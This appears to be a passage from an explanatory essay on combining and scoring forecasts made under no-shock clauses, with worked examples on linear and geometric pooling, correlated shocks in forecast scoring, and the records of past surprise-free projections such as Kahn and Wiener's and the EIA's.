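Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, gives an example that favours the linear pool. Alice thinks there is a 0.9 chance of no disease outbreak and a 0.1 chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe one. An outbreak then occurs. Averaging their forecasts after they both update gives mild and severe outbreaks a probability of 0.5 each. But Alice thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less. Averaging their original forecasts and then updating takes this into account, and gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 0.09.

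The same reasoning supports 0.425. Suppose the editor thinks that either A or B has the right forecast about everything, with equal probability. If 2030 arrives without a shock, Bayes' rule raises the probability that A is right from 0.5 to 0.75, which is A's weight in the linear pool.

However, this assumes that whoever is right about shocks is also right about AI. If skill at forecasting wars is unrelated to skill at forecasting AI, the editor can't infer from four years of peace whose AI forecast is better, and 0.55 is the right answer.

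Multiplying the 0.55 by the average chance of no shock gives 0.33 for "no shock and the milestone reached", which is higher than both A's forecast of 0.27 and B's of 0.24. The result is odd but makes sense if each forecaster could be right about one subject and wrong about the other. Combining A's view of shocks with B's view of AI gives 0.72, and the reverse combination gives 0.09. The average of these two figures and the two original forecasts is 0.33.

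Sometimes a person's answer on one subject clearly reveals something about their judgment on another. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), Mr. X asks two political science professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Given their answers, the paper concludes that Mr. X should put all his weight on one professor. Giving a 0.3 chance of no shock isn't absurd in this way, so it should probably affect the weights only a little. If the editor thinks whoever is right about shocks has a 60% chance of being right about AI as well, A's weight becomes 0.55 and the combined forecast is 0.525.

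The linear pool also gives forecasters a reason to misstate the chance of a shock. If B cares more about influencing the published number than about her own score, she can claim a 0.9 chance of no shock instead of the 0.3 she believes, which moves the pool from 0.425 to 0.55. Scoring her joint forecast discourages this.

The linear pool can link shocks to AI progress even when neither forecaster does. Suppose A and B both think a shock would make no difference to the milestone, so A gives it a probability of 0.3 with or without a shock, and B gives it 0.8. The pooled probability is then 0.425 without a shock and 0.74 with one. It rises because a shock is evidence that B is right, and B expects fast progress, just as a shock in the two-world example is evidence of the fast world. A reader who saw only the pooled numbers could wrongly conclude that the forecasters think shocks speed up AI.

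### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling gives the same no-shock forecast whether the editor pools the forecasts before or after conditioning on no shock. For two forecasters with equal weights, the editor multiplies their probabilities for each case, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For the milestone given no shock, A's odds are 3 to 7 and B's are 4 to 1. The geometric mean of the odds is

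√(3/7 × 4) ≈ 1.31

which is a probability of 1.31/2.31, or 0.567. If the editor pools the three cases in the table first, the ratio of the second case to the third is also 1.31. Ruling out a shock removes the first case and leaves that ratio unchanged, so she gets 0.567 again. She doesn't need to know how likely A and B thought a shock was.

A pooling method is externally Bayesian if pooling opinions and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion first. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the term to Madansky and describes all the methods with this property. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a narrower result about methods in which the pooled probability of each case, before rescaling, depends only on the case and the probabilities people gave it. Among these methods, only geometric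 pools whose weights add up to 1 are externally Bayesian.

A drawback of this property is that pooling can change a probability on which the forecasters agree. Suppose two people both give a shock a probability of 0.5, but if there is no shock, one gives the milestone 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Geometric pooling over the three cases (a shock, the milestone without a shock, and neither) raises the probability of a shock to 0.56. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, prefer linear pooling partly because it preserves a consensus about the evidence and other rules don't. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, argues for linear pooling on grounds of accuracy, because for any other pool there is an alternative that every member of the group expects to be more accurate. In the example above, both people expect the linear pool's Brier score over the three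 cases to be about 0.005 better than the geometric pool's.

The result can also depend on how the editor divides up the possibilities. In the original example, geometric pooling of the three cases gives a shock a probability of 0.37. If she pools only "shock" and "no shock", she gets 0.34. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* describes how its author made a conceptual mistake twice because he didn't know about this effect. An editor can avoid the effect here by pooling the probabilities of a shock separately from the probabilities of the milestone if no shock occurs.

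*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula is both externally Bayesian and free of this dependence. It also notes that Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, doubted whether such tests matter, since a pooled forecast isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. Yang proves that if a method always gives the same answer in either order and meets two conditions about respecting unanimous experts, it must adopt one expert's beliefs every time and ignore everyone else's. He therefore requires the two orders to agree only when the experts gave the observed event the same probability, a condition that linear pooling satisfies.

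Geometric pooling is also very sensitive to probabilities near zero. The table shows how the three combined forecasts change if B keeps her numbers and A lowers her no-shock forecast.

| A's no-shock forecast | Average of the two no-shock forecasts | Linear pool, then condition | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.567 |
| 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
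| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

This is reasonable if A has excellent evidence for 0.0001, but if she typed a very small number just to mean "I doubt it", she has overruled B by accident.

The editor can also decline to choose a single number. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) covers pooling with imprecise probabilities, which here could mean reporting a range from 0.3 to 0.8. That range reflects the disagreement but is too wide for most decisions.

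### What AI Impacts averaged

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave three points on a curve, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution (a curve with two adjustable settings) to each person's three points, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves at each year. Every answer assumed no major disruption to science, so this is the method that gives 0.55 in the two-forecaster example. Grace and colleagues didn't ask how likely respondents thought a disruption was, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of 0.425.

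The difference between the average forecast and the linear pool given no disruption could be small. Suppose half the respondents gave a 0.4 chance by 2047 and saw a 0.5% risk of disruption each year, while the other half gave 0.6 and saw a 3% risk. The average is 0.50, and the pool is 0.47. If the two halves had said 0.2 and 0.8, the average would still be 0.50, but the pool would be 0.41. The phrasing of the question probably matters more. In Grace and colleagues' results, people asked for the probability by given years reached 50% after 34 years, while those asked for the year matching given probabilities reached it after 17.

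One extra question would have been enough to calculate the linear pool: "How likely is a major negative disruption to science before each of these years?" The same people would have to answer both questions, because the correction depends on whether those who expect disruption also expect fast progress, which averages from two separate groups wouldn't show.

A second extra question, about the chance of the milestone if a disruption does occur, would give each respondent's unconditional forecast. The order of averaging makes no difference for unconditional forecasts. AI Impacts could also have used the answers to check how much of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts came from the clause.

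Without the extra question, an analyst can only set limits on the combined forecast. If every respondent's probability of no disruption were between 0.5 and 1, nobody's weight could be more than twice anyone else's. If half the respondents then forecast 0.2 and half forecast 0.8, the linear pool would lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

Geometric pooling would make the question unnecessary, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that he couldn't use it on these data. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves reach values indistinguishable from 0 or 1, so a few people would determine the result. An analyst could set upper and lower limits and move more extreme answers to them, but the result depends heavily on the limits chosen. Limits of about 10% and 90% roughly reproduce the ordinary average, but they are hard to justify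 because half the respondents were asked for the years in which they would give exactly those probabilities.

Adamczewski uses the median instead, though he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The median also does not account for how likely each respondent thought the condition was. He finds that the type of curve hardly affects the combined result, although some individual fits are poor, including one that turned a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%.

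His headline result has a different problem, because it mixes forecasts made under a no-shock clause with forecasts made without one. It combines answers about tasks with answers about occupations, and only the questions about tasks had the clause, as he mentions in a footnote. The combined forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Converting one clause into another

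Forecasters who use different clauses need to restate their forecasts under a shared clause before anyone combines the forecasts. For example, C might publish a 0.45 chance of the milestone if there is no war, while D publishes a 0.60 chance if there is neither a war nor a government order to halt training.

To remove the halt from her clause, D needs two more probabilities: the chance of a halt if there is no war, and the chance of the milestone if there is a halt but no war. If she says 0.25 and 0.10, her forecast given no war is

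0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475

To add the halt to his clause, C needs the same two probabilities. If he says 0.10 and 0.05, his forecast given neither event is

(0.45 − 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 0.49

| Clause | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| No war | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| No war and no halt | 0.49 | 0.60 |

C and D nearly agree under the looser clause but are 0.11 apart under the stricter one. C is less optimistic about the technology than D but expects less government interference, and under the looser clause these two differences almost cancel out. An editor who wants to know how C and D differ about AI should use the stricter clause.

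C and D each have to use their own estimates. If the editor applied C's two numbers to D's forecast, D would appear to give 0.545 under the looser clause, which isn't what she believes.

The chance of a halt must also be conditional on no war. Suppose D gives war a 0.1 chance and thinks it would raise the chance of a halt from 0.25 to 0.75. Her overall chance of a halt is 0.30. Using that instead of 0.25 would change the result from 0.475 to 0.45.

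If D gives only the chance of a halt, the editor can still work out limits for D's forecast given no war. In the running example, the limits are 0.45 and 0.70, or 0.45 and 0.60 if a halt never helps. To calculate the linear pool under the shared clause, the editor also needs the probability each forecaster gives to the whole clause holding.

Asking for a forecast under every combination of shocks becomes impractical when the list is long. Five kinds of shock can occur in 32 combinations, and each forecaster would need to give a probability and a milestone forecast for every one. It is easier to agree on a no-shock clause beforehand. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, notes that there are far fewer methods for combining people's probabilities when they cover different propositions than when they cover the same ones, and argues that four of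 the existing proposals don't work.

### Repairing incomplete and inconsistent answers

People who answer several related questions often contradict themselves. The forecaster in the running example might give 0.30 for "no shock and milestone", 0.04 for "shock and milestone", and 0.40 for the milestone overall, although the overall probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.34.

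Forecasters whose own probabilities are consistent can still produce an inconsistent average if some of them skip questions. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with three judges and two events. Alice gives the events probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20. Bob gives the first event 0.60 and both together 0.40. Chris gives the second event 0 and both together 0. Averaging the available answers gives 0.675 for the first event, 0.10 for the second and 0.20 for both. The last two averages are inconsistent because both events happening can't be more likely than the second event happening.

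Their method builds on Osherson and Vardi's proposal to find the consistent set of probabilities with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original answers. In the running example, the three answers are off by 0.06 in total, so each one moves by 0.02.

| | Original | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| No shock and milestone | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Shock and milestone | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Milestone overall | 0.40 | 0.38 |

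The adjusted answers' total Brier score is better by 0.0012 whether developers reach the milestone without a shock, reach it despite one, or don't reach it. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) presents the general theorem, which holds for any proper scoring rule with a matching measure of distance.

The choice of distance also determines which kind of pooling this method produces. Hess and Levine show that when several people estimate the probability of the same event, the distance based on the log score leads to the geometric mean of their odds. Reversing the two arguments of that distance leads to the plain average. An editor combining 0.3 and 0.8 therefore can't use consistency alone to choose between 0.567 (from the geometric mean of the odds) and 0.55 (the plain average).

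Finding the closest consistent set of answers takes too long when hundreds of people answer thousands of questions. Predd and colleagues instead divide the answers into small overlapping groups, such as two events and their combination. The algorithm cycles repeatedly through the groups, making each one consistent with the smallest possible change. The final answers may still be inconsistent across groups, but no step can worsen the total Brier score.

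They tested this on five existing sets of forecasts by students, basketball fans and homeowners. Each person had judged 34 events, including 24 combinations such as "this and not that". The table shows average Brier scores.

| Subject | Original answers | Each person made consistent | Plain average of the group | Adjusted group forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
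| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The algorithm settled within ten passes in every case. The stock forecasts took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for an earlier program.

The theorem guarantees that removing inconsistencies improves the Brier score, so only the size of the gains is informative. The gains over the plain average range from 0.005 to 0.041. The largest was for stocks, where the original answers scored worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5, and the adjusted forecast scored only slightly better than 0.25.

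Predd and colleagues also used a measure the theorem doesn't cover, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. Making each person's forecasts consistent improved this measure in all five sets. Combining the group's forecasts after that lowered it in four of them, so part of the gain in the Brier score probably came from making forecasts less extreme.

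A later paper, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about events related to the 2008 US presidential election. It reports that giving more weight to more credible judges significantly improved accuracy. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* extends the related idea of weighting people by how consistent their answers are. Consistency could help an editor choose weights for AI forecasters, which have few past scores to go by.

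These tests did not cover no-shock forecasts, and the five sets in the table contained no conditional forecasts. An editor can still use the method by asking for the probability of "no shock and milestone", then dividing the adjusted probability by the probability of no shock. In the running example, the adjustment raises the no-shock forecast from 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 to 0.32/0.60 = 0.53. The guarantee covers the total score for the three answers, but not this ratio. If no shock occurs and developers miss the milestone, the adjustment worsens the no-shock forecast's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.28.

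*Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* describes a version that keeps chosen probabilities fixed and adjusts the rest. This version also improved accuracy on the election data. An editor could use an estimate of the chance of war from people who study war, keep it fixed, and adjust the AI researchers' answers to be consistent with it.

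## When one shock affects many forecasts

A single war or depression can decide the outcome of most of the forecasts in a person's record, so a hundred forecasts may amount to only a few independent tests. This is a problem for an editor who combines forecasts and wants to give more weight to people with good records.

### The effective sample size

Suppose a forecaster makes n forecasts. Each score has variance v, and the scores of any two forecasts have a correlation of r. The variance of her average score is then

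v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the scores were unrelated, r would be zero and the variance would be v/n. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated forecasts whose average would vary as much as hers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, 100 forecasts count as 100/30.7, or about 3, independent forecasts. A thousand also count as about 3, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r. Writing more questions about the same years therefore adds very little information.

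A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In the two-world example, every milestone is more likely if AI research turns out to be easy. Suppose 100 milestones all follow that example in the same world, and a forecaster gives them all the same probability. Even if no shock occurs, the correlation r is 0.28, so her 100 forecasts count as about 3.5 independent ones.

Large test sets can have the same weakness. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting systems, drew 3,220 of its 6,402 questions from one database of armed conflicts, according to a breakdown reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). A regional war could settle many of those questions at once. Paleka and colleagues also think an event like COVID-19 is likely to affect virtually every question about the real world.

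### A better forecaster who usually loses

Suppose three people forecast many milestones due by 2030. A shock with a probability of 0.4 would affect every milestone. As in the running example, each milestone has a 0.5 chance of being met without the shock and a 0.1 chance with it. Apart from the shock, the milestones are independent.

X, Y and Z all publish unconditional forecasts. X ignores shocks and forecasts 0.5 every time. Y allows for them and forecasts 0.34. Z treats the shock as certain and forecasts 0.1. The table shows their expected Brier scores.

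| Forecaster | Forecast | No shock | Shock | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Y | 0.34 | 0.276 | 0.148 | 0.224 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.090 | 0.282 |

Y has the best overall score because 0.34 is the correct probability. But X scores better if no shock occurs, which is more likely. Y beats X only if developers reach fewer than 42% of the milestones.

| Number of questions | Chance that X beats Y |
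|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 60% |

Adding questions makes X, the worse forecaster, more likely to win. With one question, X wins only if developers reach that milestone. With a thousand, luck on individual milestones averages out, so the winner depends only on whether the shock occurs. X then wins in about 60% of histories, and adding more questions doesn't change that.

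X and Y agree about AI, since both would give each milestone a 0.5 chance if no shock occurred. Their scores on the thousand AI questions differ only because they disagree about one war.

In this example r is 0.17, so the 100 questions count as about 6 unrelated ones. Even 6 overstates how well they rank X and Y. With six unrelated questions, Y would beat X about two times in three, but with these 100 she does so only 43% of the time. The formula measures how much an average score varies, but doesn't show that the scores fall into two separate groups, one for histories with a shock and one for those without.

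With enough questions, Y almost never comes first, because X wins if there is no shock and Z wins if there is one. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example in which a hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether a second coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third always says 1/2. The average log score per flip, where lower is better, is 0.64 for the forecaster who guessed the hidden flip correctly, 0.69 for the one who said 1/2, and 0.87 for the one who guessed wrong. The forecaster who says 1/2 has the best expected score but almost never wins a long contest.

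Contestants can exploit this. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than to make each as accurate as possible.

### Reputations made in calm years

A reviewer who looks only at calm years may be very confident in the wrong forecaster. Suppose X and Y answer 400 questions and no shock occurs. X's expected lead is 0.0256. If the reviewer treats the questions as independent, the standard error is 0.008, so a lead of that size is 3.2 standard errors and looks very unlikely to be luck. X's forecasts were better for those years, but the reviewer would be wrong to expect the same in future years, when a shock may occur.

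The opposite happens after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines about people who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, including "He told us so". Z would be just as famous after a war, although his overall expected score is the worst of the three.

The risk of a misleading ranking grows with the number of forecasters. Among hundreds of people with different biases, the leader after a calm period is likely to be someone who bet heavily on calm. Luck makes the ranking even less reliable. In the simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), even 100 questions weren't enough to reveal differences in long-term accuracy, and 100 questions affected by the same shock could be much less informative.

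### What remains after cancellation

Cancelling scores after a shock makes the comparison between X and Y fair, because both would publish 0.5 with a no-shock clause and tie. But a shared shock can also cancel most of the scores. If each of 100 forecasts had an independent 0.4 chance of cancellation, about 60 would nearly always be scored. If they all depend on the same shock over the same period, either all 100 are scored or none are.

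When forecasts have different deadlines, a shock leaves only the short-term ones to score. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster makes 100 no-shock forecasts, 25 for the end of each year from 2027 to 2030, and a war begins in June 2028. The scorer cancels 75 forecasts and keeps the 25 due at the end of 2027. These test how well she predicted one calm year, which may require little more than extending recent trends.

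The same selection happens over longer periods. If the risk of a shock is 1% a month, a one-year forecast has an 89% chance of not being cancelled, compared with 30% for a ten-year forecast. If people make equal numbers of each, about three-quarters of the forecasts that get scored will be one-year forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. Giving more weight to the surviving long-term forecasts can correct this imbalance only if some survive.

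### Evidence that shocks cluster

Economic history suggests that large shocks often hit many countries at once. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) searched annual data up to 2006 for peak-to-trough falls of at least 10% in output per person. Their broadest count covers 38 countries, although some records start well after 1870.

| Period | Number of crises | Average fall in output |
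|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 46 | 16% |
| First World War | 26 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| After 1945, OECD countries | 6 | At most 16% |
| After 1945, other countries | 24 | 17% |

Two world wars, the Great Depression and the troubles of the 1920s account for 88 of the 164 crises. Ten of the 15 crises in the 1920s reached their lowest point in 1920 or 1921, and Barro and Ursúa think the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 may have contributed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had only six crises in the six decades after the Second World War, so a forecaster like X could have been successful there for a long time.

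Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) measured the clustering in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, using 2,685 annual observations of consumer spending in 24 countries. Each country's data start between 1890 and 1914. In their model, a "world disaster" can begin in any year. They estimated how likely each country is to enter a disaster when a world disaster begins and when one does not.

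| Estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| A world disaster begins in a given year | 3.7% |
| A country enters a disaster when a world disaster begins | 62.3% |
| A country enters a disaster in any other year | 0.6% |
| A country enters a disaster in a given year, overall | 2.8% |

By these figures, about 80% of national disasters begin as part of a world disaster. The correlation between disaster onsets in any two countries is about 0.48, which gives the 24 countries an effective sample size of 2. Asking whether a disaster will begin next year in each of the 24 countries therefore provides about as much information as asking two unrelated questions.

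The 3.7% is uncertain because the model clearly identifies only three world disasters, the two world wars and the Great Depression. The model also assumes that the probabilities are the same for every country and have been constant since 1890. *Empirical facts characterizing banking crises* (2019) supports the general pattern with a different kind of data, yearly records of whether each country had a banking crisis. It finds that these crises tend to strike groups of economically or politically linked countries at the same time.

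A long calm period is weak evidence that a country is safe. In the model by Nakamura and colleagues, a randomly chosen country has a 12% chance of going 72 years without a disaster, but there is a 60% chance that at least one of the 24 countries will have a calm period of about that length. They conclude that the calm in the United States since the Great Depression is no evidence against their assumption that it faces the same risks as the other countries.

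Economic disasters and shocks to AI development don't always coincide. Britain's output rose during both world wars while consumer spending fell sharply, and a government at war might similarly protect AI research. But AI development depends on a few companies and chip factories, so a shock to it would probably affect more AI forecasts at once than a typical recession affects national economies.

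### Counting each period once

One remedy is to average scores within each period, then across periods. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that duplicating a question increases its influence on a forecaster's total and suggests giving each block of linked questions equal weight.

Suppose X and Y answer 80 questions about one four-year period and 10 about each of two others, and a shock occurs only in one of the periods with 10 questions. Averaged over all 100 questions, Y's expected score is 0.263, which is worse than X's 0.250. If we instead average within each period and then across the three periods, Y's expected score is 0.233 and Y leads.

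The scorer has to group the questions from calm periods as well. If each period has 20 questions and she merges only those affected by a war into one, a calm period counts 20 times as much as a disrupted one. Someone who believes the probability is 0.34 would then get the best expected score by reporting 0.49, close to X's forecast. The scorer can avoid this by fixing the groups by date before any shock occurs.

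A more thorough solution is to score each person's forecast of every possible combination of outcomes. For 100 yes-or-no questions, that could require about 10^30 probabilities. But if the questions are linked only through one shock, 201 are enough. These are the probability of the shock and the probability of a "yes" on each question with and without it.

Scoring the whole pattern of outcomes together greatly reduces Y's penalty in calm years. If the scorer adds up separate log scores for 100 questions and no shock occurs, Y expects to finish 5.4 points behind X. Under joint scoring, Y gives the calm case a probability of 0.6 and otherwise agrees with X, so she finishes only −log 0.6, or 0.51, points behind. If a shock occurs, she would expect to lead by about 36 points. X still wins in most histories, but only by a small margin, which is appropriate because he was right about one uncertain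 event.

### Resampling whole periods

Statisticians often use resampling to find out how far luck could explain a lead. They draw items at random from the record, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the record contains. They then recalculate the lead and repeat the process thousands of times. When forecasts are linked, they should draw whole periods rather than individual forecasts.

Suppose there are four periods with 1,000 questions each, and a shock occurs in one. Y leads X by 0.0064 on average. Resampling individual questions puts Y ahead in more than 99% of samples. Resampling whole periods puts Y ahead in only 68%, because the other 32% leave out the disrupted period. The 68% figure is a much fairer measure of the evidence from four periods.

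Resampling can't add a shock that never happened. If all four periods were calm, X would lead in almost every sample, and the scorer would become more confident in the wrong forecaster.

### Reporting calm and disrupted periods separately

A scorer can publish both columns of scores, 0.250 and 0.250 for X and 0.276 and 0.148 for Y. Readers can then weight them by their own estimate of the chance of a shock. A rough estimate is enough to choose between the three forecasters, because Y is best if the chance is between 0.2 and 0.7, X is best below that range, and Z is best above it.

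Neither column should serve as a ranking by itself. The calm column favours X, and the disrupted column favours Z.

Economists have a similar problem because some forecasting models do relatively better in recessions. *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* proposes tests for such differences and uses the data to determine where one economic state ends and another begins. These tests could work well with dozens of recessions, but a record of AI forecasts may contain only one shock, and any feature of that shock could explain a difference in relative performance.

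### Staggering the questions

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each. Changing only the deadlines isn't enough, because a war in 2027 could affect all three sets of forecasts made in 2026 for 2028, 2030 and 2032. If forecasters instead make the second set in 2028, they already know about the war.

The table shows how separate four-year periods help Y, assuming that each has many questions and an independent 0.4 chance of a shock.

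| Number of periods | Years needed | Chance that Y leads X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40% |
| 2 | 8 | 64% |
| 3 | 12 | 78% |
| 4 | 16 | 87% |

Sixteen years is a long time to wait to find out which AI forecaster to trust. Shorter periods would produce results sooner but wouldn't test long-range forecasts. Starting a new four-year set every year would produce more scores, but the sets would overlap and share shocks. Even separate periods may not be fully independent, because disasters can last for years. In the model by Nakamura and colleagues, a country in a disaster has about a 49% chance of staying in it for at least four more years. Getting many separate histories quickly would require simulated worlds.

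### Asking about the shocks themselves

The scorer can also ask X and Y directly how likely a major shock is, which would at least show that they disagree about war rather than AI. But that question still has only one answer per period, and X will usually score better on it too.

Questions about smaller and more frequent interruptions would provide more evidence. The scorer could ask whether a new export control will stop a company from selling an AI chip, whether an accident will close a large chip factory for a week, or whether a named country will enter a recession. Since shocks cluster across countries, these questions should cover different years and kinds of event rather than the same recession in 24 places. A good record on them would be some reason to trust Y's 0.4, although someone who can predict factory accidents may know little about the chance of a world war.

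## What past no-surprise forecasts and scenarios show

Forecasters in other fields have long made predictions that assume no wars or depressions, and many of the dates they forecast for have now passed. Their records help show how often misses were due to shocks rather than to errors in the forecasts themselves.

### Surprise-free projections

The Hudson Institute, a think tank that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn co-founded in 1961, published some of the best-known no-surprise forecasts. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) described a "surprise-free" projection for the rest of the century. It continued 13 long-term trends, such as urbanisation and the growth of scientific knowledge, and they chose it because it seemed less surprising than any other specific future. Making the projection took some judgment. Extending current trends gave a world population of 7.2 billion in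 2000, but they projected 6.4 billion after allowing for everything else they expected.

Kahn and Wiener also listed events that the projection ruled out, including war, revolution, famine, depression, economic stagnation and Chinese economic growth of 10% a year. By official figures, China's economy did grow at close to 10% a year from 1978 to 2000. They expected the Soviet Union and East Germany to be among the world's richer economies in 2000, but neither country existed by then.

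A scorer who applied the list literally would therefore have to cancel the whole projection, including the predictions that came true. Kahn and Wiener half expected this, writing that it would be very surprising if any 33-year period did not produce many surprises. A no-surprise condition that is almost certain to fail gives forecasters almost no incentive to be accurate. Kahn and Wiener suggested that sceptical readers could use the projection mainly as "a norm for comparison and disagreement".

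Having "economic stagnation" on the list makes it easy to excuse a growth projection that was too high. US output was $692 billion in 1965, and Kahn and Wiener's best estimate for 2000 was close to $4 trillion in the same dollars, nearly six times as much. Actual output in 2000 was roughly $2.3 trillion, about 3.3 times the 1965 level. A defender could say that growth slowed in the 1970s because of the stagnation that the projection had excluded, but by that reasoning slow growth could never count against the projection.

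In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) similarly forecast that the world economy would grow somewhat faster over the next decade than its post-war average of about 5% a year, "barring extreme depression or extended recession". Growth averaged about 3%. The decade included two serious recessions, but a recession is itself a period of low growth, so this condition has the same flaw as "assuming no slowdown" in an AI forecast.

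### One hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener also listed 100 areas in which they thought technical innovation would "almost certainly occur" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. They used a scale from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45 of the 100 met that standard.

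Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident. In the book version, they wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen. He also notes that they called a second list of "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities as high as 83%. The innovations on the first list were presumably meant to be more likely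 than that. If they gave each of those a 0.9 chance, their average Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 0.5 every time.

A no-shock clause can't plausibly account for most of these misses. A forecaster who said 0.9 and had 45 hits should have had only 5 misses, so shocks would have to explain 50 of the 55 misses. No war or depression stopped scientists from learning to put people into hibernation. Political opposition helped to end plans for digging with nuclear explosives, but few other misses on the list can be explained as well.

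Some misses came from a lack of demand. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, notes that automated grocery stores were feasible but people didn't want them. Other forecasts came true later than predicted, with economical rockets with recoverable boosters arriving in the 2010s and highly effective weight-loss drugs in the 2020s.

Kay argues more broadly that someone writing in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little. Albright argues that falling costs kept the trend going by making innovation cheaper and letting more people contribute. AI depends heavily on computing, so the 80% success rate in that field is probably a better guide to AI forecasts than the 45% overall rate, though neither is a close match.

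### Energy and emissions under current law

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes projections of the country's energy use. Its main projection, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay the same and that temporary policies expire on schedule. It therefore assumes no legislative shocks, much as federal budget projections do. The table shows results from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which compares projections EIA has made since 1994 with what happened up to 2021. The figures for electricity sources start in 2006.

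| Projection | Average size of error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions from energy | 14.6% | 80% |
| Electricity from coal | 48.8% | 98% |
| Electricity from natural gas | 19.8% | 8% |
| Electricity from wind | 29.4% | 16% |
| Electricity from the sun | 46.2% | 20% |
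| Electricity from nuclear power | 3.9% | 63% |

Assuming no new laws biased the projections in predictable directions. New laws have usually made the country more energy-efficient, so projections that leave them out tend to overestimate energy use. The projections also assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire, but Congress kept extending them, which is one reason the projections for both were too low.

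Shocks also caused part of the error. The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic reduced energy demand below EIA's projections, according to its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026).

But some of the largest errors arose mainly because companies became much better at extracting gas from shale, rather than because of laws or shocks. Cheap gas then replaced coal in power stations. In some years, gas production exceeded even an alternative projection that assumed unusually large supplies and fast technical progress. The switch from coal to gas also helps explain the emissions record, because gas produces less carbon dioxide for the same amount of electricity.

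EIA doesn't say how much of the total error came from each cause, but recessions are unlikely to be the main reason for the bias. A recession reduces both energy use and GDP, so dividing one by the other removes much of its effect. Yet in the table, projections of energy use per dollar of GDP were too high even more often than projections of total energy use. New laws, a shift towards industries that use less energy, and mistakes in the model probably explain most of the bias.

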